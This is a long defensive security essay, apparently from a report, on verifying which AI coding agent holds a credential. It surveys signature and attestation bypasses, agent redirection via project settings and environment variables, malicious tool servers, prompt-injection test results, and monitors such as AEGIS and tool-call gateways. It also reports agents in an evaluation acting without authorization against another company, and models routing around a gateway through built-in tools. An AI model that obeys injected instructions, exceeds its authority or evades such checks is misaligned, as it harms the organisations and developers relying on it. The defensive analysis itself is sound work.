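A pidfd identifies a process, not the program it is running, and a Linux process can switch programs without changing its ID. macOS changes the token's version number when this happens. A Linux daemon can check the program file again just before it releases the credential, which leaves less time for an undetected switch but doesn't rule one out.

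### Files that change after the check

If another program can change a file after the daemon reads it, the digest may no longer describe what the process loads. An attacker might also restore a clean file before the check, so that the daemon hashes a file the process never used. Opening the file through the `/proc` link helps with the second problem, because the link leads to the file the process started from even if a different file now has the same name.

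A company can use fs-verity to prevent a file's contents from changing, so its digest stays correct. Kernel enforcement through IMA removes most of the delay between checking a file and running it, because the kernel verifies the file as part of the operation that runs it.

The issuer can also repeat the check. *Agent identity architectures* (Li, 2026), another design from 1Password, proposes that the issuer give an agent working unsupervised on a laptop a fresh token at each meaningful change of task. The issuer would also watch the agent's process and stop issuing credentials if its signature changes.

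Repeating a check achieves little if it reuses an earlier result. Pinto (2026), in *Trust No One*, examined Mac security products whose background services accept commands only from the vendor's own signed programs. After a program first runs, the macOS kernel keeps a record of its code-directory hash. Pinto found that an ordinary user could then change part of an application and have the altered content run under the application's trusted identity. Pinto used this to unload CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, which looks for intrusions, and to permanently deactivate the device-management software Kandji.

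An identity issuer on a Mac is the same kind of service, so this finding applies to it. CrowdStrike has added detection and prevention, and Kandji has fixed its product. Apple has indicated that it won't change the underlying design, according to UT Austin RSOC's *A Mac security tool that quietly turns itself off*, so each developer has to protect their own service.

Pinto recommends either setting a code requirement on the connection or using the caller's audit token to validate its signature again, and says either one defeats the attack. It is less obvious that the code requirement does, because the executable making the request was genuine and only other content had changed. An issuer's developers should test their check against an application with an altered resource file. If the check misses the change, they should have macOS validate the whole application.

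### Code inserted into an approved process

Tern's file can be genuine and unchanged while its process runs somebody else's code. Operating systems let debuggers read and alter other programs' memory, and they let users load extra libraries into a program when it starts. Checking a digest of the executable won't detect either of these.

Apple's hardened runtime blocks both by default, but publishers can request exceptions, which are recorded in the program's signature. Agents that contain a JavaScript engine often need one that lets the engine generate machine code as it runs. Another exception turns off library validation, which lets the program load libraries from other publishers. Whoever approves Tern can list its exceptions with `codesign -d --entitlements -` and ask Fernhill to explain any that look unnecessary. The issuer can also require the hardened runtime and refuse any Fernhill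 build signed without it.

On Linux, the Yama kernel security module restricts debugging. At setting 1, Ubuntu's default, a program can normally debug only processes that it started, directly or through other processes. Unrelated malware in the developer's account then can't alter Tern's memory or read credentials from it, which removes much of the danger that Culea describes. The setting doesn't protect Tern if the malware starts it. Setting 2 limits debugging to administrators, which is inconvenient for developers but reasonable on a server.

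Extra libraries need a separate defence, such as an IMA policy that covers them. A company can also start its server agents from a service manager that sets their environment variables.

### Verifiers that misread files

A verifier and the operating system can read the same file differently. In 2018, researchers found that several Mac security tools would accept malware as Apple's own software. MacRumors' *Third-Party macOS Security Tools Vulnerable to Malware Code-Signing Bypasses for Years* (2018) reports that the weakness dated back to 2007.

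An attacker could deceive some signature-checking tools on Macs with a file that holds separate versions of a program for different processors. The tools verified a version with a genuine Apple signature, but the Mac ran another version from the same file. Apple's own checks at launch worked correctly. The tools failed because they called Apple's verification functions without asking them to examine every version. The fix is to verify every version and require that each signature leads back to the expected signer.

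A related error appeared in ClearanceKit, a tool that controls which Mac programs can open protected files. Apple's own programs have a signing identifier but no Team ID. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-40599*, ClearanceKit treated any program with an identifier and no Team ID as Apple's. But anyone can make such a program by signing it "ad hoc", meaning without a certificate. The developers fixed this in version 5.0.5. An issuer should require a certificate chain that leads to Apple instead of relying on a missing Team ID.

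### Data outside the signature

On Windows, the verifier can read a file correctly and still miss a change, because an Authenticode signature doesn't cover the whole file. The signed digest leaves out a section of the signature block called the unauthenticated attributes. This section can legitimately hold an independent timestamp, which is added after the publisher signs.

Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025), by a former Microsoft manager responsible for Authenticode, explains that ConnectWise instead used this section to store settings in the installer for its remote-access program, ScreenConnect. One setting was the address of the server that would control the computer, and anyone could change it without invalidating ConnectWise's signature. Attackers distributed a copy that connected to their own server and presented it as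 a desktop application from the company River Financial.

A publisher rule accepts every variant that such changes produce. An App Control hash rule probably does too, because it uses the Authenticode hash. An entry with the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest rejects any altered copy. Unmitigated Risk notes that blocking bad copies by hash is hopeless, since attackers can produce any number of them. An allowlist avoids that problem because it lists only the approved copy.

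If Fernhill stored Tern's server address this way, malware could redirect a correctly signed Tern to the attacker's server. A company that uses publisher rules on Windows should therefore ask its agent vendors whether they keep any settings outside the signed data.

In 2013, Microsoft released a stricter signature check to fix a similar flaw, which let attackers add code to an unverified part of a signed file. The check was optional because enforcing it could have stopped older software from working, and Microsoft left it optional when it republished its advisory on the flaw in 2022. Administrators can turn the check on, but it may not catch data in the section that ConnectWise used. Unmitigated Risk proposes that Windows distrust any file with an unreasonably large signature block.

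A signature that covers all the settings can also mislead. Atera, another remote-access vendor, let anyone with an email address register for a trial and receive an installer tied to their account and signed by Atera. Attackers used these installers too. The signature correctly identified Atera as the signer but didn't show who would control the computer.

### The Gatekeeper findings of July 2026

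Mysk's *Silent Replacement of Trusted macOS App Executables* (2026) describes a gap in macOS's protection after Gatekeeper first inspects an application. Malware in the user's account could replace the main executable of an application that the user had downloaded from the web and already opened, and macOS would launch the altered application without a warning. The replacement needed new permission to access protected files and passwords, but macOS showed these requests under the original application's name and icon. The affected applications included Cursor and Visual Studio Code, but none from the Mac App Store.

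Apple closed the report after 40 days and concluded that it needed no security fix. It said Gatekeeper evaluates downloaded applications before their first launch and isn't meant to protect files that the user already owns and changes. The replacement also didn't inherit the original's permissions, and Apple considers it social engineering to persuade a user to grant them again. Mysk agrees that the method doesn't bypass Gatekeeper. SC Media's *macOS Gatekeeper vulnerability allows app replacement* (2026) reports that the two researchers, Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk, still consider Gatekeeper's validation too lax. They want macOS to recheck an application when its contents change.

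An identity issuer that checks the caller's signature on each request would refuse the replacement. The replacement in Mysk's demonstration had only an ad hoc signature, so it couldn't satisfy a rule that requires Fernhill's Team ID. An issuer that trusted the application's name and location, or relied on Gatekeeper's earlier approval, would accept it.

The misleading requests matter to any issuer that asks the developer for approval, as 1Password for Claude does. Mysk suggests that Apple's prompts should show the signer of the requesting program. An issuer has already verified the signer, so it can easily do the same.

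### When the attacker controls the kernel

All of these repairs depend on an uncompromised kernel. The kernel supplies the process ID, the audit token, the contents of `/proc`, and the bytes the daemon reads to compute the digest of Tern's file. An attacker who controls the kernel can make malware appear to have Tern's path and digest, and the daemon can't detect the substitution with software that runs on the same kernel.

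A well-protected signing key doesn't help when a compromised kernel misidentifies a program. In Culea's design, the issuer's key stays in a security chip on the laptop, and the authorization server verifies each credential with the matching public key. If the kernel reports to the issuer that malware is Tern, the issuer uses its genuine key to sign a false credential, and the signature passes the server's check.

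1Password therefore calls an agent on a laptop "unattestable". Li argues that no outside party can verify a local agent's claimed identity, whereas a cloud platform can identify the workload it started and issue a statement about it. Fiddler AI's *AI Agents Have an Identity Complex*, which draws on a conversation with 1Password's Jeff Malnick, makes the same comparison. An issuer can check the account, network and security group in which a cloud workload runs. A laptop has no equivalent, and it often holds recovery codes and unencrypted tokens that a local agent can read.

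The counterargument is that an issuer only has to stop the attackers it expects. Malware running under the developer's account can't change what the kernel reports about it, so that report is enough to tell the malware from Tern. Both 1Password designs accept this in practice. Culea makes the operating system "the attestation authority", and Li's issuer checks code signatures on macOS and Windows and uses IMA on Linux. Culea says this narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

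So the word "unattestable" overstates how much the two positions disagree. **Operating-system evidence can identify a program to the laptop's own issuer, but it can't by itself prove to a remote server that nobody has tampered with the laptop.** This limit matters more when malware can easily reach the kernel. Many developers have administrator rights on their machines, which makes the kernel easier to reach, and attackers have repeatedly used flawed drivers to get there.

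Because of this uncertainty, Culea's authorization server gives laptops that users enrolled themselves narrower permissions than company-managed laptops, and asks their users to confirm their identity more often. Li recommends that a local coding agent never hold credentials for production systems, which limits the harm from a compromised kernel even if the server never detects the compromise.

### Secure boot and the TPM

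Hardware can give the server evidence about the kernel. With secure boot, the laptop's firmware verifies the signature on the first program it loads, and each program then verifies the next until the kernel is running. If an attacker replaces the kernel on disk with one that lacks an approved signature, the replacement won't start. But secure boot doesn't prevent an attack on the kernel after it starts or send anyone a record of what loaded.

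A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, can provide this record. It is a security chip with registers that software can extend but can't set to a chosen value. When the firmware is about to load a file $f_i$, it sends the file's digest to the TPM, which updates a register $R$:

$$R_i = H\big(R_{i-1} \,\|\, H(f_i)\big).$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining two values end to end. The final value depends on every file and their order, and only a restart resets the register. After startup, the kernel can continue the process with IMA, which measures programs before they run, keeps a list of their digests, and extends a TPM register with each entry.

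The laptop can then prove its state to a remote verifier in four steps:

1. The verifier sends a random number, so that the laptop can't reuse an old answer.
2. The TPM signs the register values and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The laptop sends this signed statement, called a quote, along with the list of digests.
4. The verifier recalculates the registers from the list, compares them with the quote, and checks each digest against its reference values.

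If malware removes its own digest from the list, the recalculated value no longer matches. An attacker who takes over a running kernel can stop it from recording later files, but can't erase earlier entries. The list may therefore still include the program used in the attack, if the kernel measured that program before it ran. The list won't show an attack that only changed memory.

A TPM quote describes the machine, not the process requesting a credential. It can show that the laptop started an approved kernel and an unaltered host daemon, which makes the daemon's evidence about Tern more believable. Identifying the laptop by a TPM key is much less informative, because the key works whatever kernel is running. The server could require a recent quote before giving the daemon any credentials.

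Reference values are hard to keep current on a developer's laptop, because developers install new tools every week and each one adds digests that somebody has to recognize. Trzupek, in *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a presentation for DigiCert, proposes TPM attestation for hospital equipment such as MRI scanners, which have a fixed configuration. Their owner can record the expected values once, in a known good state. For laptops, a company could start by checking only the boot files, the kernel and the daemon.

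Trzupek also warns against enforcing the result at arbitrary times. If a medical scanner fails its check during a procedure, cutting off its software could endanger the patient, so he would enforce the result at startup and when the scanner requests a decryption key. A company could likewise withhold an agent's next credential instead of stopping the agent halfway through a change to production.

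Macs don't have a TPM. Apple can instead certify some facts about a company-managed Mac, including its secure boot setting, but the certification doesn't identify the program requesting a credential.

### Confidential virtual machines

The cloud operator may be the untrusted party when an agent runs in the cloud. The platform's statement about which workload it started is only as reliable as the platform. A confidential virtual machine reduces this dependence by encrypting its memory so the host can't read it. The processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report of the measurement with a key that the manufacturer certifies. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.

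Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested a similar method in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments that Amazon's own system measures. They wanted an agent's users to be able to confirm that its developer really ran an advertised guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and responses. For an input $x$ and response $r$, the enclave produces

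$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{K}\big(m,\ H(x, r)\big),$$

where $K$ is the platform's key and $m$ is the measurement of the open-source program that contains the guardrail. A user can calculate the expected $m$ from the published code. The hash of $x$ and $r$ ties the proof to one exchange, so the developer can't attach it to another response.

The researchers changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed proof in 100 and the response in 100, and verification detected every change. Running in the enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and producing a proof took about 0.1 seconds. A server that could run the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, while a small ordinary server that could run the same agent cost $0.0104. The enclave server cost more mainly because the enclave keeps its whole system in memory. Users still have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly, and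 the measurement didn't cover the outside service through which the agent called its AI model.

### Omega

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that also attests the model. Omega uses AMD's confidential virtual machines and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with similar memory protection. The virtual machine and the graphics processor authenticate each other and encrypt the data passing between them.

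Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be slow and use a lot of memory. Omega puts many agents in one machine and separates them with AMD's hardware privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level and measures the software that loads after it. The program that starts agents and checks their tool calls against a policy runs at the next level. The agents and the model run at the lowest level, where they can't alter the components above them.

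Omega measures the platform, model and agent once and stores the results. After each task, it measures the input, the user's policy and the response, and combines these measurements with the stored ones in a signed report. The user can then check which agent and model produced a particular response.

| What Omega attests | Time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine and graphics processor | 8.3 seconds | A user's first contact |
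| Model | 15.6 seconds | First use, then stored |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | First use, then stored |
| Input and response | About 0.2 seconds | Every task |

Attestation takes up to about 26 seconds for the first task and about 0.2 seconds for later ones. A new agent starts in roughly 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 for a confidential virtual machine. In a test with web-based tasks, each step took 5% to 20% less time than with a separate confidential virtual machine per agent, but 36% more on average than with ordinary containers. These step times exclude the time spent on measurement.

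The prototype ran without the measured startup or the privilege levels meant to separate agents from the monitor. Bodea and colleagues separately measured the overhead of switching between levels and estimated that it would add at most 0.03%. That is plausible, because an agent makes only a few such switches per step. But the performance results are for an incomplete system, and nobody has yet tested whether the full isolation withstands a hostile agent.

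An automated proof of Omega's attestation protocol showed that a valid report must come from a genuine Omega system, assuming that the attestation in AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware works correctly. Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks on that hardware.

### Physical attacks on attestation

Researchers demonstrated several such attacks in 2025. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and British universities, placed a device costing about $50 between a server's processor and its memory. On AMD's system, the device could make an altered virtual machine report the measurement of a genuine one. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an attestation key from Intel's older enclave technology. In October, TEE.fail extended this approach to servers with newer DDR5 memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000. It recovered Intel attestation keys, forged reports for confidential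 virtual machines, and showed how to make AI work appear to have NVIDIA's protection when it didn't.

AMD and Intel say their products aren't designed to protect against physical attacks of this kind. The attacks require access to a server, and a large cloud provider can restrict access to its own. But an attacker can buy a server elsewhere, extract its attestation key, and use the key to sign a report that contains Tern's expected measurement. A verifier that accepts any genuine processor will accept the report. To prevent this, the verifier should also check that the processor belongs to the cloud provider or to the company. An insider at the data centre could still carry out the attack, although confidential computing was partly meant to protect against insiders.

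### What a measurement leaves open

Even with secure hardware and an honest verifier, a report shows which code loaded, not whether it is sound. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as measured once they have validated it, and don't try to defend against later compromise. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the measured version of Tern to take control while it runs, its measurement stays the same.

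Jin and colleagues likewise warn against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails they tested, detected only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and proving that it ran doesn't improve that rate. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail and look for ways around it.

The verifier also needs its own allowlist of acceptable measurements, which can go out of date. For a confidential virtual machine, the list has to cover the firmware, kernel and supporting software as well as the agent, and an update to any of them can produce a new measurement that somebody has to approve.

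## What can go wrong when the approved program is genuine?

Suppose the issuer's check works. The process really is Tern 4.3, Fernhill built and signed it, and the laptop's kernel is sound. Tern can still send the company's source code to a stranger or delete a branch nobody asked it to delete, because its behavior depends on more than its executable.

The table lists the others. It assumes that the issuer checks the file the running process started from, as SPIRE's Unix attestor does.

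| What shapes the agent's conduct | Does the check cover it? | Who can change it without failing the check |
|---|---|---|
| Native executable | Yes | Nobody, if the entry names a digest |
| Interpreter, if the agent is a set of scripts | Yes | Nobody, if the entry names a digest |
| The agent's scripts | No | Anyone who can write to their folder |
| Plugins and extensions | Usually not | Their developers, a marketplace, or malware |
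| Configuration files | No | The developer, malware, or the author of a project the agent opens |
| Environment variables | No | Whoever starts the process |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Only the part built into the executable | Anyone who can edit the files that add to it |
| Tool servers | No | Their operators, or anyone who can edit the configuration |
| Remote model | No | The model's provider, or whoever controls the address the agent calls |
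| Text the agent reads while working | No | Anyone who can write a web page, bug report or file that it opens |

A Mac application's signature or an image digest would cover the agent's scripts too, but not the settings that Tern reads from the developer's home directory or from the project it is working on.

### A genuine interpreter running someone else's script

Suppose Fernhill ships Tern as Node.js scripts, and the administrator writes an entry that requires the developer's user ID, the path `/usr/bin/node` and that file's digest. Tern starts as `node /opt/fernhill/tern/main.js`, and malware starts as `node /home/dev/.cache/helper.js`. The `/proc` link leads to `/usr/bin/node` for both processes, so the attestor finds the same selectors and the malware gets the coding agent's credential. The entry approves every Node.js script that the developer's account can run, although the digest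 makes it look strict.

Malware already uses genuine interpreters. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes a worm called CHAINDROP that spread through more than 400 npm packages in August 2026. The worm looked for Bun, a JavaScript interpreter, on the victim's machine. If Bun was missing, it downloaded a copy from Bun's official release page, used it to run a malicious script and then deleted the copy. A company that had approved Bun's digest for an agent would also have approved the process running the worm. A path selector would have excluded a copy in a temporary folder but not the copy already installed for the agent.

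The issuer could read the script's name from the process's command line, but this is weak evidence. A Linux process can change the command line that the system displays for it, and an interpreter can load other code before it reaches the named script.

Changing the packaging is better. Fernhill could build the interpreter and the scripts into one native executable, or the company could run Tern from a container image and check the image's digest. On a server, the administrator can give Tern its own user account and keep its scripts where that account can't change them. The user ID then distinguishes Tern from other programs, as long as nothing else runs under that account. This is harder on the laptop, where Tern needs access to the developer's files.

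### A genuine agent sent to another server

Even a native executable's behavior depends on its settings. Claude Code reads the address of its model service from the variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which lets companies route requests through their own servers. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) reported in *Caught in the Hook* that files in a project could exploit this setting and others.

The attack required only that a developer start Claude Code in a project folder prepared by an attacker. A settings file in the folder replaced the address Claude Code sends requests to with the attacker's. Claude Code is supposed to ask whether the developer trusts a folder, but it sent requests to the new address before asking. According to Anthropic's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), those requests could include the developer's API key. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65.

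The affected versions were genuine, so both a digest entry and a publisher rule would have accepted them. Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point conclude that a project's configuration files are now effectively part of what runs.

When Tern is redirected, the server at the new address receives its requests, including any source code in them, and sends the replies. Tern treats each reply as the model's decision about what to do next, so the server's operator can also choose actions for Tern to carry out with its genuine credential.

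In October 2026, researchers described an npm campaign that redirected an agent's traffic in this way. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) reports that the attackers posed as Apex Accelerator, an investor in cryptocurrency start-ups, and offered founders free AI credits and coding tools. One of their packages, `@apexacc/cli`, was a copy of Oh My Pi, a real coding agent. KIberblick's *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm* (2026), which relays findings from Elastic and the vulnerability database OSV, reports that 1,351 of the package's 1,363 files were identical to the original's.

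Because of the remaining 12 files, the package overwrote two environment variables at startup. These variables hold the address and key for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. To the user, the agent still appeared to be using OpenRouter, but its prompts, the files it read and the output of its tools went to the attackers. When Elastic tested the package, a single read of a local file sent the file's contents to them. The package also added the attackers' tool server to the agent's settings and turned off the approval requests that normally precede tool calls.

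The Apex package was an altered copy, so an entry that covered all the package's files would have rejected it, but an entry with only the interpreter's digest would have accepted it. The redirection didn't depend on altered files, though. Malware that set the same variables before starting the real agent would presumably achieve it with all 1,363 files intact.

OSV's September entry, *MAL-2026-16012* (2026), describes a similar npm package, one of five fake coding tools from the same publisher. The package sent each request, with the developer's key, to the attacker's server by default.

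Attackers can also add a tool server without changing where model requests go. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the model reads each tool's description before deciding whether to use it. Endor Labs describes npm malware that registered its own MCP server with Claude Code, Cursor and other coding tools, then manipulated them with text from that server.

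A company can keep the model's address and the list of tool servers in centrally managed settings that project files can't override. It can also set a network rule that lets Tern reach only its model provider, the code repository and approved tool servers. The network rule is stronger if the developer's account can't change it, because it still works when malware has edited the settings.

Malware may not need to change any settings to misuse a genuine agent. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for software projects. Snyk found that the malware looked for AI agents already on the machine, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini tool, and started them with a prompt to list sensitive files. An issuer inspecting one of those processes would have found a real agent from a real publisher. Requiring the developer's fingerprint at the start of each session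 would make this attack harder, but developers who start many sessions a day may approve requests out of habit.

### Programs that the agent starts

When a developer asks Tern to run a project's tests, Tern starts a shell, the shell starts npm, and npm starts Node.js. Each is a child process of the one before. The company has to decide which of these processes may act as the coding agent.

If Tern keeps its token in an environment variable, every program in the chain normally gets the token too, because a child process receives a copy of its parent's variables. If Tern keeps the token in its own memory instead, a child has to ask the issuing daemon for one. When the shell asks, the kernel identifies it as the caller, and the daemon refuses the request because the shell's digest doesn't match Tern's allowlist entry.

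There are two exceptions. A child matches Tern's entry if it runs the same executable, as a helper started from Tern's own file would. A child can also inherit an open connection to the daemon. Linux reports the process that opened the connection, so the daemon would probably treat the child's request as Tern's. Many programming languages close such connections by default when starting another program, so a child would usually inherit one only if Fernhill made a mistake.

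| Company's choice | What it permits | Consequence if a child process is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Child processes inherit Tern's token | Any script Tern runs can use the repository | It can do whatever the coding agent may do until the token expires |
| The issuer checks each child separately and has no entry for it | Tests and compilers run, but they can't use the repository as the agent | It gets no credential from the issuer |
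| The issuer also approves `git`, the program that sends code to the repository | `git` works, whoever starts it | It can run the approved `git` to reach the repository |
| Tern alone contacts the repository and offers its children a few fixed operations | Children can request those operations | It can request them too, but nothing else |

Letting child processes inherit the agent's credentials is the most convenient choice and the riskiest. In the Axios attack, which reached OpenAI's signing job, the malicious package ran during an ordinary `npm install`. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic releases detections for the Axios supply chain compromise* (2026), on Linux, Node.js then started a shell, the shell downloaded a Python script, and Python ran it in the background, detached from the installation. If an agent had run that `npm install` with a token in its environment, the script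 would have inherited the token and could have kept using it after the agent exited.

Approving `git` as a separate program recreates the interpreter problem, since malware can run the genuine `git` as easily as Tern can. SPIRE's Unix selectors describe the caller, not the program that started it, so an entry can't require that Tern started `git`.

For a coding agent, the best choice is usually to have Tern contact the repository itself. Some existing scripts will then fail because they expect to find a token. The company can give such a script its own identity with fewer permissions, for example one that can only download packages.

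An agent's settings can also determine which child processes it starts. The CHAINDROP worm added a hook to Claude Code's settings that ran a malicious script whenever a session began. The script's parent process was a genuine agent, so any rule that trusted everything Claude Code started would have trusted the script.

### Text that changes what the agent does

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a bug report or a web page. The model may follow them as if they came from the user. The text enters Tern's memory as ordinary data, so Tern's files don't change, and the digests of its executable, scripts and configuration still match.

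Whether an injection works depends heavily on the model. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight attacks based on published agent incidents. The models that completed the evaluation refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. Two copies of Tern with the same digest could therefore respond differently to the same bug report if they call different models.

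Agents can also exceed their authority without an outside attacker. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident describes how authentic agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation acted without authorization against another company's systems. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* (2026) advises defenders to watch for outcomes, such as access to stored credentials or connections to unusual addresses, instead of trusting everything an agent's processes do.

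### Is the binary the wrong thing to identify?

Researchers raised a general form of this problem two decades ago, when TPMs were starting to let computers report the digests of their software to remote parties. Let $B(b, c, m, x)$ be the behaviour of a binary $b$ with configuration $c$, model $m$ and input text $x$. (The model is an addition for AI agents.) The company wants some property $P$ to hold, such as "never changes the main branch without review". A digest check establishes only that

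$$H(b) = d.$$

The issuer may refuse a good program, because a different binary $b'$ can also satisfy $P$. It may also accept a harmful program, because $b$ can match and still violate $P$ for some $c$, $m$ or $x$.

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) emphasized that a digest describes a file but gives no direct information about what the program does. The digest stays the same when an attacker takes over a flawed program. A remote verifier also needs a long list of digests to cover every acceptable version. The paper proposed running the program inside a trusted virtual machine, software that executes portable code and can observe it as it runs. The virtual machine would check properties of the program, such as whether it obeyed a stated security policy, and report the results to the verifier.

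Sadeghi and Stüble (2004), in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, were more concerned with the effects on computer owners. If access to data depends on an exact configuration, a harmless security patch can lock the owner out. The owner also has to disclose exactly which software the computer runs, and a powerful vendor could use that information to exclude a competitor's equally safe product. They proposed that the verifier ask for a property instead, and that a trusted party certify which configurations have it, so that computers with different configurations could pass the same check.

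The objection is stronger for AI agents than for the software these researchers had in mind. Claude Code has a new release almost every day, so its digest changes unusually often, and a model's response to unfamiliar text is much harder to predict than the behaviour of ordinary code.

Exact identity is easy to check. Computing a digest requires no judgement, and two verifiers with the same file always get the same answer. How a program will behave is far harder to establish. No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do a particular thing, so somebody has to evaluate each program or restrict it while it runs. Both approaches still depend on exact identity. A certificate that Tern has some property has to specify exactly which build of Tern it covers, and a remote party has to know that the trusted virtual machine is genuine.

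Exact identity also supports accountability. If the issuer logs the digest with every credential, the company can find out after an incident which version of Tern acted, which other laptops ran it and who signed it. A record showing only that "a program certified as safe" deleted a branch would be much less useful.

This is a good argument for keeping the digest check, but a company still can't use the digest to predict how an agent will behave. It couldn't simply switch to certified properties either, because nobody can yet certify the property it would most want, that an agent will ignore hostile instructions. The properties worth requiring now are those that software outside the model can enforce, such as a list of addresses the agent may contact.

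### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Another response is to measure more of what determines the agent's behavior. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a system for agents that make requests to other organizations. Each organization runs its own certificate authority. The agent's identity token can list its approved model, its approved tools, and the digest of its system prompt. With each request, the agent's host sends a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiving organization compares the report with the token. The system also checks the agent's certificate and each attempt to read or write data.

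The researchers tested the idea by simulating eight organizations in a single process, although the attacks involved only two of them. They ran 14 attacks against agents using five models. Each attack was normally given five wordings and run three times per wording on each model, for a total of 75 trials. A panel of AI models judged whether the system had stopped each attack.

| Attack | Stopped just before adding the configuration check | Stopped after adding it |
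|---|---|---|
| Someone substitutes another model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 52% | 52% |

The model substitution is the most informative result. The replacement model did its job, so its behaviour didn't reveal the swap, and only a comparison with the approved model detected it. The prompt injection figure didn't change because the injected text isn't part of the system prompt.

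Turning on all the checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. The researchers ran three of the attacks only with no defences and with the check that stops them, and inferred the other results. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

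These percentages depend on the choice of attacks, many of which target a specific check, so they don't estimate how many real attacks the system would stop. Results for attacks that no check targeted still varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between runs. Four of the five judging models were also tested.

The simulation also left out much of what an attacker would target. It compared values within one process, not signed reports from separate hosts. It checked only one tool, by its module and function names, so changed code that kept both names might pass. It didn't measure the agent's binary, container or host. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could report false values, which hardware attestation might address. They released a separate package with signed reports, but the experiments didn't test it.

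If the model runs remotely, Tern's host can report the model name it requested, but it can't confirm that the provider ran that model or left it unchanged.

### AEGIS

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, which checks what an agent does instead of what it consists of. AEGIS is designed for shared supercomputers, where an agent runs with its user's full access and may read files that other users have written.

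Before the agent starts, the system gets a profile of what its task requires. The profile specifies which files the agent may open, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. A person can write the profile, or an AI model can draft it from a description of the task. While the agent works, a monitor on each machine records the agent's requests to the kernel to open files, connect to the network or start programs. Every second, the monitor sends a signed record to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on the violation, the verifier can have the system slow the agent down, remove its file access, suspend it or end its job.

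The verifier also compares actions across agents. If one agent writes a file and another reads it soon after, the verifier can flag a possible attempt to pass data between them, even if each action looks harmless on its own.

In tests on real hardware, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in each of three trials. The median detection delay was about 500 milliseconds, mainly because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay was five seconds. The central verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. The monitor added more overhead. In tests that only opened or read files, opening took 24% longer and reading took 28% longer.

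AEGIS detects a violation only after it has begun. The attacks sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, which is a tiny part of a scientific dataset but enough for many API keys. A company that used this method for Tern would still need to keep valuable secrets away from Tern.

The system raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions across six workflows. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent and typical, a system with a 7% false-alarm rate would still raise no alarms in 42 actions about one time in 20. At that rate, an agent that took 300 actions a day would cause about 21 false alarms.

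The design assumes that the kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler are sound and the profile is good. An action the profile allows is not a violation, whoever prompted it. Li and colleagues found that a minimal profile covering only file paths detected none of the four attacks in a controlled test. A profile is probably easier to write for a genomics job with known inputs than for a coding agent, which may have good reason to open any file in a project and run unfamiliar commands.

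### Why permissions should stay narrow

With each of these gaps, the repository receives a valid credential for the coding agent, but the credential doesn't show whether Tern is following the developer, a bug report or an attacker's server. The coding agent's permissions therefore limit the damage.

If the coding agent may write anywhere in the company's repository, an injected instruction to add an access key or change the main branch will succeed. If the agent may only create branches whose names begin with `tern/` and open pull requests from them, the repository rejects both actions without having to detect the injection. The attacker can still get the agent to propose bad code, but another person has to approve it before it reaches the main branch.

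Kodathala tested a more detailed version of this control. His gateway runs on a separate machine and checks each tool call against a policy that the agent can't read or change. The policy can restrict both which tools the agent uses and the inputs it gives them, such as the recipients of a payment. With the gateway on, none of the eight attacks succeeded against any of the 15 models. In a separate benchmark of banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker but also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

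The gateway works only if the agent cannot bypass it. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools left on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action without contacting the gateway. The repository should therefore enforce Tern's limits itself, so that they apply whichever tool or child process makes the request.

Narrow rules for single actions can still add up to broad access. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, warn that individually authorized steps can together produce a result that nobody approved. For example, Tern might have permission to read a private project and to post comments on a public one. An injected instruction could make it use both permissions to publish the private code.

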